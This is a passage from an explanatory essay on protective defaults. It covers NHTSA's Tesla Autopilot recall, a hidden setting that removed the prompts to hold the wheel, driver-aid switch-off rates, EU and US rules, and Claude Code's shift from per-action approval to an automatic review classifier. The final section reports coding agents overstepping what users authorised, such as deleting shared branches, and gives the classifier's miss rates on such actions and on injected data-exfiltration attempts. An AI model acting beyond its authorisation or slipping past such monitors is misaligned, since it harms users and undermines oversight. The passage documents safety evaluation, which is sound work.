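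NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" because Autopilot could do a lot and was easy to switch on, but had a weak attention check. Autopilot also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and shut Autosteer off if they persisted, so drivers who learned this had a reason not to steer. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed their help automatically.

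### The recall of December 2023

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. Tesla held then, and still holds, that the driver operates the car and is responsible for its movement.

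The remedy was a software update, so no owner had to visit a garage. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an exceptionally high share, but it counts cars that received the software and does not show how many were using all of it.

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the first investigation, NHTSA opened another, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy worked. Part of the concern, as set out in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), was that owners had to opt in to some of it and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, goes through the five parts:

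| Problem | Tesla's remedy | NHTSA's concern or question |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers confuse the modes | An option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk | It was off by default on recalled cars, and drivers could switch it on or off, even while moving |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | How does this address the defect, and how many warnings do drivers get? |
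| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they engage it | Closer monitoring just after engagement | Tesla had since changed the sensitivity and timing of this check |
| Drivers stop supervising during a trip | A one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts | How many strikes, strikeouts and suspensions have there been each week? |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only | What testing with people supports the design? |

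The second remedy continued to let drivers choose which roads to use Autosteer on. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* assured owners that the recall did not disable the feature. Drivers could still use it on city streets, but the car checked them more strictly as it approached a junction.

The single-pull option addresses the mode error. Under the original double-pull setting, one pull of the stalk starts cruise control and two pulls start Autosteer as well. If the driver then overrides the steering, cruise control stays on. With single pull, one pull starts both functions and a steering override cancels both, so the car slows noticeably and the driver can feel that something has changed, even after missing the chime and the icon.

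But on a recalled car the owner had to find the single-pull option in a menu, and an owner who had never lost track of whether Autosteer was on had no obvious reason to look for it. One argument for Tesla's choice is that changing the controls overnight in two million cars could have confused drivers who were used to pulling twice. Tesla could have reduced that risk by asking every driver to choose on the next trip. NHTSA asked the company to explain the default and to report how many cars had single pull switched on each week.

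The Model S manual can also mislead a driver who does switch on single pull. One note correctly explains that under this setting an override cancels cruise control too. A second note, a few lines down, says that cruise control stays on after an override, without mentioning the setting. A 2026 Model 3 manual still listed the choice between single and double pull, though on that car the driver clicks a button on the wheel.

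NHTSA's laboratory tested the updated software with the cabin camera covered and found no difference from the old software in when the warnings began. The stronger attention check therefore seems to have depended on the camera. If so, cars without a camera would not get the stronger check, and drivers could avoid it by covering the camera.

NHTSA had by then counted 20 crashes of the same three types in cars with the remedy installed. Nine were frontal, six followed a loss of grip and five followed an unintended override, so the update did not end any of the three types. Twenty in a little over four months is a much lower rate than the 216 that investigators had counted in the year to August 2023. But the later count was preliminary, and Tesla was still sending the update to older cars, so the comparison can't show how much the remedy helped.

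In the letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had released two other updates outside the recall. These were meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes. Tesla had until 1 July 2024 to answer. NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing decision on RQ24009, two and a half years after opening it.

### The hidden setting called "Elon mode"

In June 2023, while the first investigation was still under way, an anonymous researcher known as Green reported finding a hidden Autopilot setting that removed the prompts to hold the wheel. Green had root access, which gives full control of the car's software, and had previously unlocked features Tesla had not released.

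Green, not Tesla, came up with the nickname "Elon Mode". Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot’s ‘Elon Mode’ is not really called that* (2023) reports that the setting's name in the software suggested that executives used it for testing. Green guessed that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, used it to try out new versions.

Green drove about 600 miles in "Elon Mode" and said it had "no nags", as owners call the prompts. CleanTechnica's *What Is Tesla FSD Beta “Elon Mode” And What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) reported that the braking was also gentler and that Green suspected other changes. Green's car had no cabin camera, so the drive could not show whether the mode also turned off camera-based warnings. Fung's *Washington investigates Tesla’s ‘Elon Mode’ autopilot* reported that CNN could not verify the claims or Green's identity.

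NHTSA's acting chief counsel, Donaldson (2023), wrote to Tesla on 26 July that the agency had become aware of an Autopilot configuration that let drivers go for extended periods without a prompt to apply torque to the steering wheel. The agency worried that more drivers would try to activate it now that it was public knowledge. The legal order attached to the letter was more cautious, and cited information "suggesting that it may be possible" for owners to change the setting.

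The special order required Tesla to answer ten requests under oath by 25 August, with fines of up to $26,315 a day if it did not. NHTSA wanted to know:

- when Tesla had put the setting into its engineering cars and its customers' cars, how many had it, and in how many it was on
- how to turn it on and off, and what else it changed
- why it was in customers' cars at all, and whether Tesla planned to enable it there
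- what Tesla had learned from driving with it, including any crashes or near misses

Tesla answered on time but asked for confidential treatment and got it, so the public still does not know how many cars contained the setting or whether any ordinary customer used it. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla was "allowing some drivers" to go without the prompts, which went further than the public evidence. Electrek noted in *Tesla Autopilot’s ‘Elon Mode’ draws attention from regulators* that Green had reached the setting only through root access.

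The hidden setting was a bypass, like the PROGRAM position on the Triconex key. But the Triconex manual described PROGRAM and anyone at the cabinet could see the key, while Tesla owners could not learn of their bypass from a manual or menu. It may have done no harm if only Tesla's own testers used it, but Tesla had at least considered relaxing the check for customers. At the end of 2022, Musk agreed with a suggestion that drivers with more than 10,000 miles on FSD should not get the steering-wheel alert, and promised an update in January, as Bishop reported in *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (2023). Such drivers know the system well, but they may also be the most used to trusting it.

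### How strictly FSD watches the driver

Since then Tesla has moved FSD from checking hands to checking eyes, which is better in principle because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. Release notes for version 12.4, collected in Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.9.5 (FSD 12.4)*, describe warnings from the cabin camera that escalate if the driver keeps looking away. The car now prompts the driver to apply force to the wheel when the camera can't clearly see the driver's hands and arms.

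Tesla tells owners in the Model Y manual that the camera-based driver monitoring system "cannot be disabled". Tesla itself can change how strict the system is, and has done so several times. In 2025, FSD version 13.2.9 became more tolerant of brief glances away from the road. The release notes did not mention the change. Owners noticed it, and a Tesla vice president then confirmed it and called it "much needed", according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*.

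When a user asked whether version 14.2.1 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) allowed texting, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", as quoted in TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows*. Electrek noted that texting while driving remained illegal in almost every US state and that FSD was still a Level 2 system. The Model Y manual forbids handheld devices and warns that the car will remind a driver who picks one up.

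In May 2026 a Teslarati tester used a phone for 80 seconds with version 14.3.3 running and got no alert. The next month Tesla announced better tracking of the driver's gaze and better handling of eyewear in its release notes, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026). *Issue 412* of the newsletter tesletter reported that how strictly the car checked the driver now depended on the speed profile, a setting for how assertively the car drives. The fast "Mad Max" profile warned drivers quickly, while "Standard" still allowed long periods of phone use.

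These are informal tests by enthusiasts, and a few drives can't show how the software behaves in general. If the results are right, a driver who picks a gentler driving style also picks a weaker attention check, perhaps without knowing it. There is a case for linking the two, because a faster car leaves less time to react, but a pedestrian can step out in front of a car in either profile. A driver who learned how long they could look away under one software version may also be wrong about the next.

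Tesla has kept some stricter defaults. For example, a driver who starts FSD in a parked Model Y must press the brake pedal to confirm, unless someone has switched that step off.

### Investigations and product names in 2026

NHTSA has two large investigations into FSD, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). One, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and followed several crashes and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. The other, which NHTSA escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether FSD fails to detect poor camera visibility or warn drivers about it.

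In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of Congress, asked the government to act on the misuse of both systems. He cited 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. A reliable attention check should have stopped those cars, though the videos can't show how common such cases are. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested the check with the camera blocked, or with drivers wearing hats or sunglasses to defeat it.

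NHTSA also sends special teams to investigate individual crashes. It had opened nearly 50 such investigations of Teslas since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In the latest case, a Model 3 reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman, who was standing inside according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026).

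*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a New Jersey crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla reported to the government that driver assistance was engaged, but the public version of its report is partly redacted. Knowing that the system was engaged does not show the public which warnings the driver got or whether the driver had tried to take over, and finding out depends largely on who can read the car's data recorder.

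Regulators have also objected to the names. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, and that other makers prefer words such as "assist" or "team". It thought the name might lead drivers to trust the system too much, but did not measure this effect. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving (FSD) "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading. In the United States it is still sold as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Earlier that year, however, Tesla had changed "Autopilot" to "Self-Driving" in the car's menus, according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*.

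Tesla's advertising can also conflict with its instructions. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, contrasted Musk's claim that the system gives older people safer mobility with the fine print, which requires the 93-year-old in a Tesla advertisement to watch the road. The people who would benefit most from a self-driving car may be the least able to supervise it.

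### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla argues that Autopilot makes driving safer, and has published the average miles between crashes with the system on and off. The main criticism, made in *Nhtsa adas self driving crash data tesla*, an article copied on the website techyes, is that Tesla leaves out where the driving takes place. Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Tesla intends Autosteer for highways.

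The mix of roads alone can produce a large difference. If *h* is the share of miles driven on highways, then

crashes per mile = *h* × highway rate + (1 − *h*) × rate on other roads

An example with invented figures shows why the published averages can't settle whether Autopilot makes driving safer. In this example, Autopilot has no effect, and cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles are on highways, there will be one crash every 3.1 million miles with Autopilot on and one every 1.3 million miles with it off. Autopilot would look more than twice as safe only because more of its miles were on highways.

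NHTSA also found that the crashes Tesla learns of automatically are mostly those that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that Tesla usually counts only those crashes in its published rates. Airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look about five and a half times safer than they were. Comparing Autopilot with other Tesla driving avoids that error, but still leaves out most minor crashes.

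NHTSA's crash counts may also make Autopilot look worse than its rivals, because Tesla receives crash reports automatically while most other makers hear about crashes mainly from customers. NHTSA said it therefore did not rely on a simple comparison of rates and also looked at what happened in each crash. Its findings show that the attention check let inattentive drivers carry on, but not whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents. In 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on and off, and with and without the recall remedy. With those figures it could compare crash rates for the same models under the old and new attention checks.

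## Driver aids that start switched on: what drivers do with them

With ordinary driver aids, the person drives and the car warns or steps in when it detects a mistake, whereas a driver using Autopilot supervises the car. These aids therefore reveal little about how well people oversee machines, but they provide some of the best measurements of how long people keep a protective setting. Many carmakers fit similar aids, and researchers can check the car's controls to see whether each one is on.

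The main measurements cover front crash prevention, lane departure systems and speed warnings. Front crash prevention warns of a collision ahead and usually also brakes by itself (automatic emergency braking, or AEB). Lane departure systems warn a driver who drifts out of the lane without indicating, and most can also steer the car gently back. Speed warnings alert a driver who exceeds the limit.

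### How many cars had the aids on

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has several times sent observers to dealers' service departments to check the settings on customers' cars. ITS International reported that in the first study, of 184 Hondas, all but one car had forward collision warning on, but only a third had lane departure warning on. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) found lane systems on in 51% of 983 cars from nine makers, observed in 2016.

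By 2023 the rate was much higher. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, found lane systems switched on in 87% of 2,384 cars from six makers, at ten dealerships around Washington, DC. They excluded cars driven fewer than 100 miles, whose owners had had little time to decide whether to keep the systems on.

| Maker | Cars | Lane system on | Visual speed warning on | Audible speed warning on |
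|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 325 | 78% | 30% | not offered |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | 78% | not offered |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | 81% | 82% (of 11 cars) |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | 76% | 87% (of 8 cars) |
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | 22% | 2% |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | 90% | 15% |
| All | 2,384 | 87% | 70% | 14% |

The speed warning columns cover only cars that had the function, 1,214 for the visual warning and 763 for the audible one.

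Lane systems were switched on most often in Mazdas and Volvos, which made up 60% of the cars. Counting each maker equally would give an average of 77%, and the rate across the other four makers' cars was 73%. Part of the rise since 2016 therefore reflects which makers were included. But the rate for systems that can steer also rose among Fords, Hondas and Volvos, so drivers' habits or the systems themselves must have changed too.

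Automatic emergency braking (AEB) was on in 93% of the 293 cars in which owners could switch it off and have it stay off. That group was small because most of the makers had removed the off switch or made AEB come back on at every start. The lowest rate was 86%, for Ford's F-150 pickup. Ford lets owners turn AEB off on that model because they may attach equipment such as a snow plough to the front bumper.

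Checks at a service desk can't show what drivers do on the road, but data from crashed cars show a similar pattern. Cox and colleagues cite a study of event recorders from crashed Hondas, which found that front crash prevention was on just before the crash in twice as many cars as lane departure warning. The dealership samples also come from a prosperous, mostly urban area, so the rates may not hold for the whole country.

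### Why drivers keep some aids and not others

Drivers have more reason to put up with front crash prevention than with lane departure warnings. Studies reviewed by Cox and colleagues found that a collision warning combined with automatic emergency braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by up to half, while lane departure warnings cut the crashes they are meant to prevent by 3% to 11%. Lane warnings also go off far more often in normal driving, partly because many people change lanes without indicating. In surveys, drivers found them more annoying than collision warnings and gave annoyance as a main reason for switching warnings off.

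The type of alert also matters. In the 2016 sample, lane systems that alerted drivers by vibrating were 16% more likely to be on than those that made a sound. In a separate field study, drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. Hyundai and Kia still relied mainly on sounds in 2023, and their lane systems were off most often. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* concludes that carmakers have largely solved the problem of annoying lane alerts.

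Ford fits this explanation less well. Its cars vibrate the steering wheel, but only 35% had the steering help on, and another 42% had only the warning on. Across all makers, drivers were more likely to leave a system on if it could steer than if it could only warn, but the sample included just 22 cars with warning-only systems.

After adjusting for the maker and other differences, Cox and colleagues found that lane systems controlled through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those controlled by a button. Only Honda, Mazda and Volvo sold both designs, so the adjusted figure depends on their cars. The design made almost no difference in Mazdas, where at most 1% of cars had the system off with either one. However, Mazdas with the menu also had a button that turned the aids off until the next start. Observers recorded the menu setting, so they would have counted the system as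 on even if the owner pressed that button on every drive.

Speed warnings provide the clearest evidence on the effect of the factory setting. According to its manual, the 2017 Mazda CX-5 arrives displaying the speed limit but with the warning off. Of the Mazdas observed, 77% were set that way and 22% had the visual warning on. Honda delivered three of the five versions in the study with the visual warning on, and it was on in 78% of the Hondas. This gap resembles the one researchers found when employers changed the default for pension saving. But the comparison is between different cars and owners, only 60 of the cars were Hondas, and Cox and colleagues had to assume that the CX-5's factory setting applied to every Mazda.

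Most of the evidence fits a limited rule that drivers tend to leave a default protective function on when it is useful and quiet, and to switch it off when it is a nuisance. Automatic emergency braking, which rarely acts, stayed on in nearly all the cars. Drivers left lane systems on more often as carmakers replaced beeps with vibrations and corrective steering.

The 14% rate for audible speed warnings may be further support, but it is hard to interpret. Volvos made up 580 of the 763 cars that could sound a warning, and 85% of them had the sound off. Cox and colleagues give factory settings only for Mazda and Honda, so Volvo owners may have turned the sound off or may never have turned it on. Mazda probably delivered its cars with the sound off, so few Mazda owners had a chance to tire of it. The sound was on in 16 of the 19 Hyundais and Kias that could sound a speed warning. That is a tiny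 sample, but it suggests some drivers will live with a noisy aid. In an IIHS survey that Cox and colleagues cite, over 60% of American drivers said they would be open to keeping an audible speed warning on.

These rates show that most drivers kept their protective defaults, which qualifies the expectation, drawn earlier from the pension research, that people will drop them. AEB doesn't affect a driver until there is an emergency or a false alarm, so in daily use it is no more trouble than having no protection.

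### The European rule: back on at every start

Intelligent speed assistance reads the speed limit from road signs, maps or both, then warns the driver or holds the car's speed down. European law made it compulsory for new types of car in July 2022 and for practically all new cars on 7 July 2024, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026).

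The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). On switching off, they provide that:

- the driver must be able to turn the system off, either completely or only its warning or speed control
- the maker may let the driver silence a single warning, or keep the visual warning without sound or vibration
- the system must come back on each time the driver starts the car, though the maker may make this depend on the driver's door having been opened
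- a constant light must show that the whole system is off, while a partial switch-off needs a signal for only ten seconds, or until the driver cancels it
- turning the system back on must take no more actions than turning it off

The rules set no minimum number of actions for switching the system off, so a carmaker can offer a one-press shortcut. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had asked for a required sequence of actions, so that drivers would not confuse switching the system off with briefly overriding it. It also wanted to exclude warnings that start with a light and add a sound later, which it called "neither appropriate nor effective", but the Commission allowed them.

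A shortcut matters because of how a reset works. Let *d* be the share of drivers who dislike the system, and *p* the chance that one of them switches it off on a given trip. If everyone drives equally often, then

share of trips with the system on = 1 − *d* × *p*

If the car remembered the last setting, drivers who dislike the system would need to switch it off only once, and the share of trips with it on would eventually fall to 1 − *d*. Suppose 40% of drivers dislike the system (*d* = 0.4). With a remembered setting, it would eventually be on for 60% of trips. With a reset, it would be on for 80% of trips if those drivers switched it off half the time, but for only 62% if an easy shortcut led them to switch it off 95% of the time. A reset works well when drivers are forgetful, but much less well when they switch the system off out of habit. The IIHS rates don't measure the size of this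 effect in practice, because the researchers deliberately excluded systems that reset.

The warning threshold may encourage that habit. The regulation treats a car as within the limit until the speedometer shows more than 1 km/h above it, and lets carmakers add a tolerance of up to 3%, or 1.5 km/h at a limit of 50. In the IIHS survey, 80% of American drivers said they would accept a warning sound at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. A higher threshold could still reduce speeding. In an American trial with alerts set at 8 mph over the limit, drivers spent significantly less time above that speed.

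EU rules published on EUR-Lex require emergency lane-keeping systems only to warn the driver when a car crosses a dashed line, not to steer. The stated reason is that unnecessary interventions might prompt drivers to switch the system off and lose its protection.

### The American rule: no off switch

The United States plans to go further for AEB. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* forbids makers to provide any control that puts AEB in a mode below the standard's performance requirements. It makes exceptions for police vehicles, low-range four-wheel drive, "tow mode" and cases where another vehicle system would interfere with AEB. AEB must also return to the maker's original default mode each time the car starts, unless the driver had left the car in a low-range setting for off-road driving. None of the exceptions mentions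 snow ploughs, so Ford might have to remove or redesign the F-150's off switch.

The standard is not yet binding on new cars. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 with a deadline of 1 September 2029 for most makers, and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), NHTSA left the rule largely unchanged after carmakers asked it to reconsider, and their trade association went to court in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

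On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 1 September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the change. Early tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems do not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

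It matters how often AEB brakes for no reason, because without an off switch, drivers can't disable a system that brakes wrongly, and regulators can't use switch-offs as a sign that something is wrong with it. The carmakers' association said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The standard includes two tests for false activation, in which the car drives over a steel plate, the kind used to cover holes in roadworks, and passes between two parked vehicles, but these can't reproduce every situation in traffic. NHTSA has now asked the public for data on false braking.

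### Complaints and surveys since the rules took effect

Drivers and reviewers have complained loudly about the new warnings. *Cette décision devrait mettre fin aux horribles bips des nouvelles voitures* (Sabbadini, 2026), in the French magazine Journal du Geek, describes cars that sound loud warnings at the slightest drift or a little speeding, and beep for reasons nobody can remember. In November 2026 the British magazine Auto Express tested the aids in seven popular cars because speed and driver-monitoring systems were making owners mad, according to Gibson's *Why's my car beeping and bonging at me?* The same month, Matthew Avery of Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, promised to improve driver assistance, which *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (McNamara, 2026) calls critical but flawed.

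Some of the warnings are wrong. Rzeczpospolita explains that speed assistance can't always distinguish signs for the car's own road from signs for a parallel road. Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports a German study in which false alarms made drivers less willing to accept driver aids.

In a survey of 1,350 British motorists in summer 2026, 21.3% said they disabled automatic emergency braking and nearly 18% avoided lane-keeping assistance, according to Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026). Many complained that the aids were too aggressive and caused more trouble than they prevented.

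IIHS observers found the braking function off in 7% of cars, about a third of the survey's AEB figure. British drivers may be less tolerant of the function, or their cars may brake more abruptly. But the survey, which a car dealership group commissioned, relied on self-reports, and someone who turned AEB off once in a car park may have answered yes. The IIHS observers saw the actual settings, though in older cars and another country.

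EU rules require carmakers to report the share of time or distance that people drive with speed assistance on and off, and how long drivers leave it on before switching it off. Carmakers must report separately on warning sounds, vibrations, pedal feedback and speed control, so the figures could show whether drivers switch off versions that sound a warning more often than the quieter ones. National authorities had to combine these figures and send them to the Commission in July 2024, and then at least every six months for two years.

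## Claude Code: from asking permission to automatic review

The observations of parked cars suggest that most drivers keep a protective default if it rarely bothers them. Programmers who use AI agents had a default that interrupted them all day, and by mid-2026 many had loosened it. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, so that a second AI model reviews risky actions and the user no longer has to approve each one.

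### What a coding agent can do

A coding agent is a language model with tools for working on software. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results until the task appears finished. Its most powerful tool is the shell, a text interface through which it can do almost anything the user's account permits. A shell command can run a test, but it can also delete a folder, send files to a stranger or shut down a company's servers.

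The model only proposes these actions, and Claude Code, the program around the model, controls whether they run. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do. A team that writes "never touch the production database" in its instruction file has therefore written a policy, but it needs a permission rule in the configuration to block the commands.

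### Six modes and three kinds of rule

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a page of the current manual, describes six operating modes:

| Mode | What runs without a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project and other actions that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the project |
| Plan | Reading and exploring, but no edits until the user approves a plan |
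| Auto | Whatever the classifier does not block |
| Don't ask | Only harmless or pre-approved actions, with everything else refused |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no checks |

Manual mode is approval control because most edits, shell commands and network requests happen only after the user approves them in a permission prompt. Users can adjust any mode with rules. An allow rule lets a class of actions run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. Deny rules work even in bypass mode, where allow rules have no effect.

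In plan mode, Claude studies the project and presents a plan. The user can send it back with comments, approve it and then check each edit, or approve it and let Claude carry on in auto mode. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, Claude carries on in bypass mode instead of auto mode.

A status bar shows the current mode, but users can still make mode errors. Pressing Shift+Tab switches to the next mode, and Claude Code does not ask for confirmation when the user reaches auto mode. A user who has enabled bypass mode passes through it on the way to auto. In plan mode, the same keys normally leave the mode, but they approve the plan if a finished one is waiting for an answer. As on the Airbus at Bangalore, a routine input can have an unexpected effect because of a state the user has overlooked.

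Manual mode is called `default` in the settings file, even though new sessions now normally start in auto mode. An administrator who sees `default` in the file could easily take it to mean whichever mode Anthropic currently ships as the default.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article, describes the design at its launch in March 2026. Each action goes through these steps:

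1. Claude Code checks the action against the user's rules and a built-in list of safe tools. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
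4. If the first stage objects, a second stage examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If the second stage blocks the action, Claude learns why and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

The classifier has to work out what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent starts deleting branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, so the classifier should block the deletion.

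The classifier makes this judgement from the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier towards a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain a prompt injection, meaning text that an attacker has planted to hijack the agent. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Because of these removals, the classifier lacks some context. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

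Auto mode also suspends very broad allow rules until the user leaves the mode. Many users had let Claude run any Python program without asking, and a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. If those rules stayed in force, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

The fallback to a person is a limited safeguard because it depends on what the classifier has blocked. A user finds out when the classifier blocks three dangerous actions in a row, but not when it wrongly approves one.

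Some of the rules have changed since March. The launch article listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch as an action to block, but the current manual allows it by default. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit on blocked actions, since nobody was there to ask. Now Claude keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run. Other rules have become stricter. For example, if Anthropic's server is supposed to review an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code now refuses the action. After Buncefield, investigators wanted the same fail-safe behaviour from fuel tank sensors.

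A user can also clear many blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough to let Claude overwrite a branch's history, because the user has to name the branch. Users can also block an action that the rules would allow, with an instruction such as "don't push". However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if the message with the instruction disappears, so does the restriction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

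### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the launch version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
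| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With the second stage, auto mode interrupts users much less often, but it also lets through more than twice as many real dangerous actions as the first stage alone. Anthropic accepted this trade-off. In a session with 200 ordinary actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17, while both stages together would block about one.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate in cases like these is about 9% to 30%. The sample is small because each case required somebody to catch an agent attempting something dangerous in real work.

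In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes) as permission to overwrite a branch's history. The current requirement that users name the specific action addresses this kind of mistake, but Anthropic has not published a new error rate for the 52 cases.

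### How the default changed

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and made it generally available on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Until August, new sessions started in Manual mode, so users had to choose auto mode.

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the individual Pro and Max plans and on the Team plan would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall's *PSA* (2026), an article on the technology site 9to5Mac, reported the change when it took effect. Anthropic also stopped charging users on these plans for the classifier's computing costs. On 22 October, Anthropic updated its announcement to say that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, on the same plans.

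Anthropic gave Enterprise customers more time. In August it kept auto mode optional for them so that administrators could review it, and promised to notify them before changing the default. The Claude Code changelog records the change on 28 September. Since then, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise, unless someone has configured another mode. In the other Claude apps, Enterprise organisations had not yet switched when Anthropic posted its October update, in which it promised to email their administrators before the switch.

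Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. An administrator can choose a different default for everyone or turn auto mode off completely. When a script starts Claude Code and nobody is watching, it now starts in Manual mode too, and it refuses anything that would need approval unless the script's author has arranged for it.

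A company's written policy can therefore become false without the company changing its settings. Suppose an Enterprise customer wrote in July that its developers approve every shell command Claude runs. If it relied on the built-in default, that statement became false when its developers installed the September update.

Critics have objected to how Anthropic introduced the change. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, a post on a software engineer's blog, argued that it "may have loosened your team's safety posture without anyone signing off on it". Vonk (2026), who had already chosen auto mode in June, pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Ganglani also described the change as quiet, which is only partly fair, because Anthropic announced the August change a week ahead and Claude Code shows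 a notice the first time the new default puts a user in auto mode. The September extension to every plan was easier to miss, since it was one line among dozens in the changelog.

Auto mode removes a check for users who read every prompt, but adds one for users who had allowed every Python program. People who had set bypass mode as their default have the fewest checks, yet the new default does not automatically reach them, because a user's explicit choice takes priority. Claude Code may only ask them once whether they want to switch.

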